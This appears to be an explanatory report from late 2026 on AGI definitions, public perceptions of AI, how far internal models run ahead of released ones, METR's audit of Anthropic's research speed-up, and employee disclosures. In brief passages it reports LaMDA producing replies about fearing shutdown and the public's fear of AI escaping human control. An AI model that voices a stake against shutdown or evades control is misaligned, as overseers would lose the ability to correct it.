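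The rates exaggerate how often people will get false answers in ordinary use. Jackson and colleagues chose questions that were difficult for leading models, and a model that can search the web doesn't have to rely on memory. The rates also cover only one kind of self-knowledge. A model that correctly answers "I don't know" when asked for a date may still fail to detect that its plan for a project is unworkable.

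### Acting in the physical world

Several tests that researchers have proposed for AGI require a body. The AGI Society lists the coffee test, named after Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, in which a machine must enter an unfamiliar home and make a cup of coffee. Another is the robot student test, in which a machine enrolls at a university and earns a degree as a person would. A language model can't take either test by itself, but it could control a robot that does.

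Models are getting better at the planning this would involve. On a new test of how well language models understand, plan and act in the real world, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 79 and Fable 5.2 scored 75. Artificial Analysis says that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models can now do most of the test's basic tasks, and it is adding harder ones. But the test is still a preview, and its basic tasks are much easier than cooking in a stranger's kitchen, where ingredients may be hard to find and equipment may need setting up.

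Whether physical ability matters for AGI depends on the definition. Morris and colleagues leave physical tasks out, and Marcus dropped cooking from his own list when he made his bet with Miles Brundage. A good argument for leaving them out is that paralysis, like blindness or deafness, doesn't take away a person's general intelligence. The argument against is that a large share of human work is physical, so an AI without a body could replace people in only some jobs.

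Understanding the physical world is different from having a body. Judging whether a shelf will hold a row of books, or how to get a sofa around a corner, is an intellectual task. Researchers could test this ability without a robot by having a model watch a video and tell a person what to do. If its instructions were clearly unworkable, the model would have failed at something AGI should be able to do, even under a definition that doesn't require physical abilities.

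The same distinction applies to Walsh's prediction that Astra will fail at trivial things an eight-year-old can do. People who leave the body out of their definition won't be persuaded by a failure to tie shoelaces or catch a ball, but they would have to take it seriously if Astra couldn't follow a story or learn a card game that a child could.

### Generality or reliability

An AI lacks generality if it can't do some kinds of task however often it tries, and it lacks reliability if it can do them but often gets them wrong. Users can often make up for poor reliability by checking the work or running the model again, but this doesn't help if the ability is missing.

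Guessing at facts is mainly a reliability problem, since a user can look up the answer. The inability to learn permanently is closer to a gap in generality, because a model that keeps nothing from its first nine attempts at a task will do no better on the tenth. How much of this gap remains depends on how well the notes a model saves work over months. An inability to choose worthwhile problems would also be a gap in generality, but the evidence so far is thin. The need for enormous amounts of data mostly makes training expensive, except in fields where the data don't exist.

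Marcus questions how robust Astra's abilities are, and he wrote in September that as far as he knew, no AI had yet done any of the ten tasks in his bet. In November, Marcus (2026) argued in *The great Generative AI unraveling* that studies showing a poor return on investment seem to support his old warning that language models are unreliable. He allowed that "there is an argument that things are improving," but doubted that they would improve fast enough to justify the money. Poor returns are weak evidence about ability, though, because they could also come from high prices or from companies that haven't learned to use the models.

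Severe unreliability can also amount to a lack of generality. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, credits GPT-6.2 Astra with "very high intelligence" and "very low wisdom." He says it solves extremely hard problems but has great difficulty working out what the user wanted. A programmer can often get around this by writing clearer instructions. But working out what other people want is much of the job of a manager, a teacher or a shopkeeper, and a model that regularly gets it wrong can't do that job.

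## Does public understanding lag behind what the systems can do?

OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) says that most of the world still thinks of AI as "chatbots and better search," and that the gap between how most people use AI and what it can do is "immense." This combines three claims, any of which could be true without the others. People may not know what current systems can do. They may expect slower progress than specialists do. Or they may use weaker tools than the best available, or use good ones only for simple jobs. Survey results differ for each claim.

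### What people think AI can do now

Americans disagree about how well AI thinks. In a 2026 YouGov poll, 33% said AI can currently think better than the average person, 29% said worse and 25% said about the same. They were almost evenly split on whether it thinks better than the average college professor (30% to 29%). None of these answers is clearly wrong, because "thinking better" is as vague as "AGI."

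Answers about particular tasks are easier to check. In its 2025 poll *Artificial Intelligence*, YouGov asked how capable AI was at ten tasks compared with people who do them professionally. This table combines the "much" and "somewhat" answers for six of them.

| Task | AI better | About equal | AI worse | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translating languages | 42% | 23% | 22% | 12% |
| Creating software | 29% | 24% | 27% | 20% |
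| Conducting scientific research | 24% | 20% | 39% | 17% |
| Diagnosing medical conditions | 20% | 21% | 43% | 17% |
| Driving cars | 16% | 15% | 54% | 14% |
| Conducting therapy | 11% | 14% | 58% | 17% |

The even split on software was reasonable. In METR's trial that year, experienced programmers took longer with AI than without it, but in other tests, models finished programming jobs of several hours. The answers about research were also reasonable in 2025, but would be harder to defend after the mathematical results of 2026.

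Small changes in wording can make the public look much better or worse informed. In late 2025, Anthropic surveyed 51,993 Americans for its Public Record study. oracore.dev's *Anthropic's survey turns AI anxiety into policy* reports that 75% judged AI at least as good as people at research. In the YouGov poll, 44% said the same about "scientific research." Some of Anthropic's respondents may have taken "research" to mean looking things up, which chatbots do well.

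In 2021, the Allen Institute for AI, a research group in Seattle, asked 1,547 American adults 20 true-or-false questions about what AI could do, and only 16% passed, according to Cosmic Log's *Are you illiterate about AI?* (2021). *U.S. Adults Fail AI 101* puts the pass mark at 12 correct answers, while Cosmic Log says it was more than 60%, which would mean 13. Someone guessing at random would get at least 12 right 25% of the time and at least 13 right 13% of the time, so the pass rate was about what guessing would produce.

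That was a year before ChatGPT came out, so it is weak evidence about people who have since used AI every week. A new quiz would also go out of date quickly. In 2021 the researchers asked whether AI can write its own programs, and hardly anyone would now dispute that it can.

Few people seem to make the opposite mistake of thinking AI has feelings. In an older British poll by Public First, 5% thought the most advanced AI could feel pain, while 70% thought a goldfish could. But when the pollster asked which animal's intelligence AI most resembled, the most common answer, at 27%, was a human adult, which many scientists at the time would have called too generous.

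### What people expect by 2030

In August 2026 Anthropic asked the public and its own staff mostly the same questions. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found that the two groups had very different expectations.

| Question | US adults | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| AI will be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
| A task takes a quarter of the time or less with AI (adults who use AI at work) | 26% | 59% |
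| AI will be able to do at least 80% of their current work by 2030 | 5% | Over half |
| Average share of their own working hours that AI could do by 2030 | 28% | 75% |

The polling company Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 adults from an opt-in online panel and weighted the results to match the population. Anthropic polled 1,334 employees from all departments and did not weight their answers. Park's *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary of the study, explains that the Nobel question was one of eight about tasks, starting with everyday emails. Respondents said when AI could do each task as well as a skilled professional, whether or not anyone would use it that way.

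Between 12% and 21% of the public answered "don't know," depending on the question. The researchers left these people out of the percentages, so the 39% who expect a Nobel-level discovery are between 31% and 34% of everyone asked. Staff couldn't answer "don't know," though they could skip a question. The panel also leaves out adults who don't use the internet, who probably know less about AI than most.

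The two groups gave similar answers about what AI can do today, which is some of the best evidence against the claim that the public doesn't know what current systems can do. The similarity also suggests that Anthropic's staff don't exaggerate everything about AI. But a list of eight tasks is a coarse measure. Two people may agree that AI can write software as well as a professional even if one has watched an agent work unaided for a day and the other has only read about it.

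The staff may be better informed about the future, but part of the gap between their answers and the public's probably comes from their jobs. Much of the work at an AI company consists of programming and running experiments, which current models do unusually well. A roofer who expects AI to do a tenth of roofing work and a programmer who expects it to do four-fifths of programming work may both be right.

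Sacher and colleagues fed each person's answers into an economic model, as Park describes, to calculate how fast the US economy would grow in 2030. The median was 5.4% for the public and 17.1% for staff, and beliefs about time savings contributed most to the difference. Staff may be right about the time they save on their own tasks, but a growth forecast based on those savings will be too high if most workers save less. Even the public's median is about twice the usual growth rate of recent decades.

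Differences between jobs can't explain the different answers to the Nobel question, because both groups were predicting the same event. One possible reason is that people who expect AI to transform science are more likely to apply to an AI company, and they profit if it succeeds. Another is that staff see new models before the public does and use them all day. The survey can't separate these explanations.

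A survey of Anthropic's customers suggests that using AI affects what people expect of it. Anthropic (2026) began surveying users of its model Claude in April, and over 35% predicted that AI would be able to do most of their work within a year. These users don't work for Anthropic, but people whose jobs suit Claude are more likely to use it, so the survey can't show that using it changed their minds.

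Past forecasts provide a better check. OpenAI predicted in November 2025 that AI would make "very small discoveries" in 2026 and more significant ones from 2028, but AI systems solved several famous open problems in mathematics in 2026. Ajeya Cotra's forecast of time horizons was also much too low. Insiders' high expectations for research deserve to be taken seriously, since they have recently mostly underestimated progress.

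Insiders have been less convincing about the economy. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in June that significant, lasting job losses might be "an intrinsic property of the technology." Peter McCrory, an economist at Anthropic who co-wrote the expectations study, saw no significant effect on the US labor market so far, and unemployment was 4.2%. McCrory's finding doesn't refute Amodei, who was talking about the future. But knowing what a model can do isn't enough to predict how quickly employers will change how they use it.

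The public has sometimes expected faster progress than specialists. GovernanceAI's *High-level machine intelligence* describes a 2018 survey in which Americans gave a 54% chance that, within ten years, machines would do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median person. Public First's respondents expected human-level AGI between 2030 and 2039, sooner than the consensus of AI experts. Specialists include both university researchers and staff at leading AI companies, and the public may expect faster progress than one group but slower progress than the other.

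Expectations can also change fairly quickly. When Morning Consult repeated its survey in September with 7,613 adults, the share expecting a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 had risen from 39% to 44%. Between the two surveys, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and published its Navier–Stokes proof, though the polls can't show that either event caused the rise.

Even people who follow the field closely can fall behind within a day. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) recalls a dinner in California in November where a guest asked how long AI would take to prove the hypothesis and suggested "several more years." Aaronson advised the guest not to be sure of such things anymore, and woke up the next morning to news of the proof. A day after his post, YouGov asked Americans in *Do you think AI will be able to solve math problems*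 (2026) whether AI will be able to solve problems that the best human mathematicians can't, although it had already done so.

### Which tools people use, and for what

*Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports that 65% of American adults had used a language model in the past week, up from 52% in early 2025. Even among adults without a job, about half were weekly users. The 65% figure does not distinguish people who asked a free chatbot for a recipe from people who left an agent running overnight.

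Most of this use appears to be simple. In YouGov's *AI Usage* (2026), an April poll of 1,082 adults, 60% had used AI to look up an answer and 40% to clarify a complex topic. Only 29% had used it for help with work tasks, and 24% to draft or proofread something. These uses give people little chance to see what the newest systems do best, such as working for hours on a computer program.

People in some jobs hardly encounter AI at work. Groundwork Collaborative's *AI at Work* (2026) found that three in ten American workers use AI on the job at least weekly. Among white-collar workers, 54% use it at least monthly, compared with 21% of blue-collar workers. Half of workers who earn less than $50,000 and have no college degree never use it at work.

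The choice of model matters too. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, has a 50% time horizon of a few hours, while Astra, released just over a year later, has a horizon of about a work week. A person who tried AI in the summer of 2025, found it disappointing and stopped is therefore judging AI by a much weaker system than those now available. Using an older model puts even skilled users at a disadvantage, as METR found when it compared Anthropic's Opus 4.6 with Fable 5.

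So the claim about tools has better support than the other two, at least if it means that most people use AI for much less than it can do. It is less clear that they use it badly, because many people have no four-hour programming task to hand over, and a plumber who uses AI only to look up parts may already get most of the available benefit.

Not knowing the jargon also doesn't mean that someone can't use the tools. In a YouGov poll (2026), only 34% of Americans, and 41% of people who use AI daily, knew what "LLM" stands for (large language model). A daily user who doesn't know the abbreviation may still know which kinds of email the model gets wrong.

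### Does worry show that people have noticed?

Americans are increasingly uneasy about AI. A poll by the Associated Press and the research center NORC found that 64% think it is developing too fast, 27% at about the right pace and 8% too slowly. About eight in ten want the government to make keeping AI under human control a high priority (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). In a June survey of 3,488 adults by the Pew Research Center, 52% were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021, and 71% expected it to reduce the number of jobs over the next two decades (Tangermann, 2026, *The AI Industry Has Fumbled Its Public Image*).

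These results suggest that the public has noticed AI developing, since people think it is developing too fast. But they can hold that view without knowing much about what the systems do. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press that he could picture self-driving trucks running up and down the interstate day and night. His worry is reasonable, but it is about what AI might do to his job one day and doesn't show whether he knows what current models can do.

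Pew Research Center (2025) found that AI experts were far more positive than the public about AI's potential, including its effect on jobs, so people who worry more about AI don't necessarily know more about it. Pew's Eileen Yam told the podcast host Robert Wiblin that the public fears AI will erode human abilities and escape control. The two groups differ partly over whether the changes will be good, and someone could expect the same progress as an AI researcher but dread it.

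The Pew polls can't show what Tangermann concludes from them, that the more people see of AI, the less they trust it. Concern about AI and use of it have both risen since 2021, but the people who became more concerned may not be the ones who began using it more. To find out, researchers would have to survey the same people over time.

### Why people might underrate AI

One proposed explanation is that people judge AI by their own experience of it. *We're living in an AI twilight zone* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) compares two imagined people. A mid-career manager has little time to experiment and uses AI mostly for searches, emails and presentations. A data scientist at Anthropic watches new models improve all day and discusses them with colleagues at night. The manager finds the technology pleasant but doesn't understand the hype, while the data scientist thinks it will change civilization.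 The surveys of how people use AI fit this explanation fairly well.

Another explanation is that the largest recent gains came in fields that few people can judge. Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* describes how the leading models struggled with arithmetic three years ago, nearly matched the best high-school competitors last year, and now solve problems that had stumped mathematicians for decades. Very few of the people who can check a sum can read the disproof of the unit distance conjecture.

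Everyday questions are also rather like a saturated benchmark. Once a chatbot reliably gives good recipes for lentil soup, a user asking for one won't notice much difference in a much more capable successor. Mistakes remain easy to see, and someone who catches a model inventing a fact may reasonably trust it less, even if it can do graduate-level physics.

The public also distrusts the companies that could tell it about these gains. Leodex's *Anthropic Survey* reports that 15% of respondents in the Public Record trusted AI companies to decide how AI is developed and used, compared with 43% who trusted independent experts. Among Americans aged 18 to 34, more than three in four don't trust Anthropic's Dario Amodei to act responsibly with AI, and roughly 70% distrust OpenAI's Sam Altman, according to The News International's *75% don't trust Anthropic's CEO, new survey finds* (2026).

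VandeHei and Allen observe that almost anything AI companies say sounds suspicious. If the companies warn of disaster while spending hundreds of billions of dollars to speed up development, critics see it as hypocrisy or marketing. Some of this suspicion is justified, since companies choose which test results to publish. But people who dismiss everything the companies announce will also dismiss results that outsiders have checked, such as the mathematical proofs.

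News coverage may add to the confusion because it concentrates on danger. In September, one Anthropic employee's warning that AI could end humanity drew 142 million views on X, by VandeHei and Allen's count. A reader could follow that story closely without learning what any current model can do. The companies also have new models weeks before the public does, so their staff are sometimes talking about models that no one else can see.

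### Slow adoption without ignorance

OpenAI treats the gap between what AI can do and how people use it as a sign that the world hasn't caught up. *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, interprets the gap differently. They expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity and other general-purpose technologies did, because several slow steps separate a new method from its economic effects.

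Invention produces a better model, and innovation turns it into a usable product. People and companies must then adopt it, and its use must spread through whole industries. Each step has its own speed limits. A hospital with access to an excellent diagnostic model might still need to fit it into its record system, train its staff and decide who is responsible for mistakes. On this view, we should expect light use of any powerful new technology, so light use of AI doesn't show that people have misjudged it.

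Agents' weak results at real work support Narayanan and Kapoor. If an agent fails at more than half of freelance projects, a business has good reason to adopt it slowly. OpenAI partly agrees. It expected daily life to feel "surprisingly constant" even with much better tools, because people's habits have so much inertia.

But the essay mainly explains why economic change is slow, which leaves open whether people have an accurate idea of AI. Adoption could be slow for good reasons while most people underrate the technology. Its forecast was also partly about how quickly AI would have effects, and the mathematical discoveries of 2026 show that effects can come quickly in a field where a computer can check the result and no one has to reorganize a workplace first.

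One way to separate ignorance of what AI can do from the tools' real limits would be to give people the best tools for several months and see whether they keep using them. Programmers have more or less run this trial already, and many declined to join METR's second study because they did not want to work without AI. But programming suits AI unusually well, and in a similar trial, most nurses or shop managers might go back to their old methods.

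Some people don't want to use AI however good it is. According to oracore.dev, nearly half of those in the Public Record wanted no AI involvement in their own work, even for tasks they thought it could do well. Better information about what the models can do might not change their minds.

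## How far ahead of released models are the companies' internal ones?

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, it was already using a stronger model. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company had been training the new model since August 28 and had set a large team of agents to work with it on famous mathematical problems on September 1. People who tried Astra on the day of its release had no way to find out that it wasn't OpenAI's best model.

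In the 2026 cases with usable dates, companies seem to have had their models roughly one to three months before the public did, possibly longer. OpenAI had GPT-4 for about seven months before releasing it in 2023. But models now improve much faster, so the gap in ability may be nearly as large as it was then.

### Why companies hold models back

Some delay is unavoidable. A company can use a model while still training it, as OpenAI did in September. Before customers can use it, staff must finish training it, test it, fix what they can and set up enough computers to serve everyone who wants it. Safety work can add to the wait, as it did when OpenAI held Astra back for more tests of its hacking abilities.

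Cost can also widen the gap, because a company may find an expensive model worth running for a few hundred researchers long before it can sell the model to millions of people. Anthropic charged about five times as much for Claude Mythos Preview, its strongest model in the spring, as for its previous best. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, considers whether the model suddenly pulled ahead simply because it was larger.

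Companies may also want to keep a model from competitors. Anthropic's August risk report describes an unreleased "Model 2" that scored 62.8% on a test of how well models can substitute for the company's researchers, compared with 54.8% for Mythos Preview and 50.3% for Mythos 5. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, suggests that Model 2 may have been too specialized for outside customers or too dangerous to release, or that Anthropic may have worried it would speed up other developers.

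In 2026 the US government became another cause of delay. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes a June executive order that called for a "voluntary framework" under which companies would give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

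During those 19 days, the public fell further behind Anthropic's staff even if the company improved nothing. Outsiders also can't easily tell how many other delays the government caused. The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

A late release can also mean that a company is behind. Google made Gemini 4 Argon generally available on October 13, almost six weeks after Astra came out, and it entered Artificial Analysis' index in ninth place, according to the forecasting company FutureSearch (2026). A DeepMind employee had told Axios (*Google's slump in AI race driven in part by low morale*, 2026) that Google had not prioritized coding agents while it raced to defend its search business from ChatGPT. A company's newer model also isn't always stronger than its older one. Mythos 5 scored lower than Mythos Preview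 on the test of whether a model can substitute for researchers.

### Five dated cases

The best way to estimate the gap is to compare the date of a model's first known use inside a company with its release date. The company may have used the model earlier, so most of these delays are minimums.

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, according to its system card, a document about a model's abilities and risks that companies usually publish at release. The company released GPT-4 in March 2023. Some people had unknowingly used it a month earlier in Microsoft's Bing search engine.

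METR tested Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026. In April, Anthropic announced the model but gave access only to selected organizations because of its hacking abilities. This case sets no upper limit on how long the public can wait for a particular model, but people don't need that model if they can get an equally good one elsewhere. If Astra was at least as capable, the public had caught up with Mythos Preview within about six months.

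The programmer Simon Willison (2026) noted on August 1 that OpenAI had used "an internal version of Astra, our next major model" to solve ten open problems in mathematics and computer science. OpenAI released Astra 33 days later. It must have been using the model for some time before it announced the ten proofs, so the delay was longer than 33 days.

OpenAI said the model behind the Navier–Stokes proof was "significantly more capable than GPT‑6 Astra." Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* also reports that the public could not use it. OpenAI was still training the model when it announced the result, and had switched the agents to a version with more training partway through the work. The delay before release was two to three months if this training led to GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out in November, and already more than three if OpenAI still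 had not released the model by December 5.

It is hardest to date the version of Claude behind the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. On August 10, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) described an "unreleased research version of Claude" that had tried and failed to prove the hypothesis but had improved a longstanding related result. Anthropic's Levent Alpöge announced the proof on November 20. The Straits Times' *Anthropic researcher says AI chatbot Claude solved math's greatest riddle* (2026) mentions the August model but doesn't identify the version Alpöge used.

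It might have been the August model, a successor or even Fable 5.2, which Anthropic had released 11 days before the announcement. The August model may have reached the public under another name. The delay would be about a month and a half if it became Opus 5.5, which came out around the end of September, and three months if it became Fable 5.2.

| Model | First known internal use | Public release | Delay |
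|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | August 2022 | March 2023 | About 7 months |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 | Selected organizations only, from April | Weeks for those organizations; no upper limit for the public |
| GPT-6 Astra | August 1, 2026, or earlier | September 3, 2026 | At least 1 month |
| OpenAI's Navier–Stokes model | September 1, 2026 | November, if it became GPT-6.2 Astra | 2 to 3 months, or longer if still unreleased |
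| Claude research version | August 10, 2026, or earlier | Uncertain | At least 1.5 months if it became Opus 5.5, or 3 if it became Fable 5.2 |

These cases are not a random sample, because companies tend to reveal an internal model when it has done something impressive or when they are about to sell it. If a company quietly abandons a model, or keeps one for its own use without mentioning it, outsiders have no dates to compare.

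### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR has seen more of a leading company's internal evidence than almost any other outsider. Between August 12 and October 29, a small METR team worked inside Anthropic to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The team's combined hours equaled those of about two and a half full-time employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the team held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use the company's models for free for the work.

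In findings published on November 5, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was quite uncertain and would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or 3 times.

Much of the public evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have gained points on this index 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

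When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR said this might be because the index underrated Anthropic's earlier models, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. In the first case, some of Anthropic's apparent acceleration wouldn't be real.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues at the AI Futures Project calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that, if so, AI alone is making progress about 1.7 times as fast. Taking 80% of one doubling gives a similar number, 2^0.8, or about 1.74. Less than three months earlier, the group's most aggressive forecast had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4%.

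METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. AI was speeding up the people who build the models, but METR reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help. Anthropic's researchers, however, described "signs of life."

Readers can't check most of the reasons for these conclusions. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. The removed material included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it wanted to protect confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers."

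That reason is believable, since details of what makes training more efficient would help any competitor. But Anthropic also benefits from deciding what the public sees. Partway through, the company dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and improving its models' abilities, before METR had reached any conclusion about it. METR also acknowledged that criticizing redactions could lead companies to deny it access in the future. It criticized the redactions anyway, which is some evidence of its independence.

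One METR team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. This gives little reason to reject the estimate, but its wide range deserves as much attention as the "twice as fast" in the headlines. The benchmarks used for the estimate are also increasingly saturated, and METR was unsure how closely they track ability outside well-specified tasks.

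### Google DeepMind's different result

Google DeepMind reported in October that AI had not significantly sped up its own progress. According to Decrypt, the company's internal index of its models' abilities had risen at a steady rate. Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which DeepMind put down to more computing power and organizational investment.

Both companies could be right. Google had given coding agents less priority, so it may have gained less from them. METR's lower figure for all developers is also consistent with some speeding up less than Anthropic, or not at all. But the two companies used different indexes, and DeepMind assessed itself, while Anthropic had let outsiders examine its data.

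DeepMind's account has since become less clear. Its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said in an interview published on November 29 that recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, was a major factor in the company's recent gains, according to The News International. DeepMind may have changed its view as newer models came into use, or Kavukcuoglu may have described the same facts more enthusiastically. Either way, it would be a mistake to apply METR's estimate for Anthropic to the whole industry.

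### The same delay, a larger gap

If a company improves its models faster but keeps releasing them after the same number of months, the public falls further behind. Suppose a company always waits three months to release each model, and its internal models gain one point a month on some index. Its newest release is three points behind its best internal model. If the company starts gaining two points a month, the gap grows to six points. If METR is right about Anthropic, a three-month delay now covers as much progress as a six-month delay did in 2025.

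Suppose a released model has a 40-hour time horizon and an internal model is three months ahead of it. If horizons still doubled every seven months, the internal model's would be about 54 hours. With the recent doubling time of 3.6 months, it would be about 71 hours.

By the same arithmetic, the gap in ability between internal and public models has hardly shrunk since GPT-4, although the delay before release has fallen by more than half. GPT-4's seven-month delay was about one doubling at the time, so OpenAI's staff might have had a model with twice the horizon of anything the public could use. A delay of three months is now about 0.83 of a doubling, or a factor of 1.8.

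This assumes that internal models follow the same trend as released ones, which nobody outside the companies can verify. The gap is smallest just after a release and grows until the next one.

Besides getting models earlier, companies can use far more computing power on a single problem than almost any customer can. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), puts the difference at something like 10,000 times. Willison calculated that the text OpenAI's agents produced in their work on the Millennium Prize and related problems would cost $15 million at Astra's public prices, including about $6.5 million for Navier–Stokes. OpenAI executives gave reporters a similar figure, "millions of dollars," according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). Even if OpenAI had released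 the model that day, hardly anyone could have afforded to repeat the work.

### What outsiders can infer

Published proofs are the strongest evidence about internal models, because people and computers can check them without trusting the company. If a company publishes a proof that no released model could have found, it must have a better model. But the proof doesn't show how often that model failed. When OpenAI announced the ten solutions, it said each had cost less than $2,000. Willison pointed out that it had not disclosed how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success.

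A proof also reflects human help. OpenAI's researchers moved agents to Navier–Stokes after the agents had solved a related problem, gave them that solution, and passed useful ideas between groups. The result came from the model, the money and this help combined, so it would be a poor guide to what one copy of the model could do for an ordinary user.

System cards and risk reports cover more abilities, as well as failures, but the company chooses the tests and writes the summary. In its February report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) reviewed the report and agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no."

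METR was convinced partly by its own tests and partly by the absence of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any key field of research. That absence was evidence because many outsiders were using the model. A lack of such reports about an internal model proves very little, since the only people who could make them work for the company or have agreed to keep its secrets.

In the public summary of its August risk report, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2." *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less certain. Anthropic's central estimate there was just under two. It thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall." METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the indicators.

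The public statement was defensible, since 1.97 is less than 2, but most readers would have imagined a lower number. The difference also affected a safety rule. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

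On November 10, Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. Investors can sue over false or misleading statements in such a filing, so companies have good reason to be careful. But a filing has to describe risks to the business, so a company may report that it has met a threshold without giving the dates or test scores that would show how far ahead its internal models are.

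The timing of announcements is weak evidence too, because a company can choose when to announce a result it already has. A run of announcements in one month doesn't show that its models improved suddenly that month. Alpöge published the Riemann proof the day after Anthropic's stock market debut and acknowledged that people might view the timing cynically.

Some companies have begun to give outsiders more access. In September, Anthropic signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that the company was giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. The company said it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of the information could help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive.

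Evaluators with this access can compare internal models directly, which can change estimates of how fast AI is progressing. According to Mowshowitz, including Anthropic's internal models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9. This made it much harder to argue, as someone looking only at the public models could, that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate.

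## What have employees and whistleblowers disclosed, and how far can it be trusted?

People who work at AI companies use models that nobody outside can try, so they may know things about AI's abilities that the public doesn't. Their employers approve some of what they publish, such as research papers and risk reports. Employees also sign open letters, explain in public why they resigned, talk to reporters anonymously and report concerns to the authorities. They may reveal what a model can do or how a company tests and controls it, or they may only give an opinion.

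KFGO, an American radio station, listed three "alarm bells" from OpenAI employees in a single week, but none of the employees explained what an unreleased model could do. A researcher quit over advertising in ChatGPT. OpenAI fired a safety executive who had opposed AI erotica, and accused her of sex discrimination. She called the accusation "absolutely false." An engineer wrote on X of finally feeling "the existential threat that AI is posing." The researcher and the executive objected to company policies, and the engineer described a feeling.

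Most of the well-known disclosures contain many opinions and a fair amount about safety practices, but very little about capabilities. The most precise information about internal models has come from the companies. For example, OpenAI gave the dates on which its unreleased model worked on the Navier–Stokes problem.

Employees can also be frank about danger in authorized publications. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested using perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, to coordinate an industry-wide slowdown (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI chief scientist thinks 'perplexity' might be the key*). But a company can also hold back findings it dislikes. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* describes one such accusation. OpenAI denied it, saying it had expanded its economic research.

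### Early claims, 2022 to 2024

In June 2022 Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, said publicly that LaMDA, an unreleased language model he had been testing, was sentient. He published an edited conversation in which LaMDA's replies described a fear of being turned off. Google called the claim "wholly unfounded" and fired him in July for breaking its confidentiality rules.

Lemoine's transcript showed that a program could converse more fluently than most people outside the industry knew. Anyone could confirm this less than six months later by using ChatGPT. But the transcript was not good evidence for Lemoine's belief that LaMDA felt fear, because a model trained on human writing would probably produce sentences about fear whether or not it felt any.

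In November 2023, two anonymous sources told reporters that, shortly before OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, staff had sent it a letter warning of a discovery that could threaten humanity. The reporters could not see the letter, and the staff who wrote it did not respond to them (The Japan Times, 2023). Q*, the project behind the discovery, could reportedly solve grade-school mathematics problems. Reporters later traced OpenAI's first reasoning model, released in September 2024, to the same project. The sources were therefore probably right that OpenAI had found something important, though that model did not threaten humanity.

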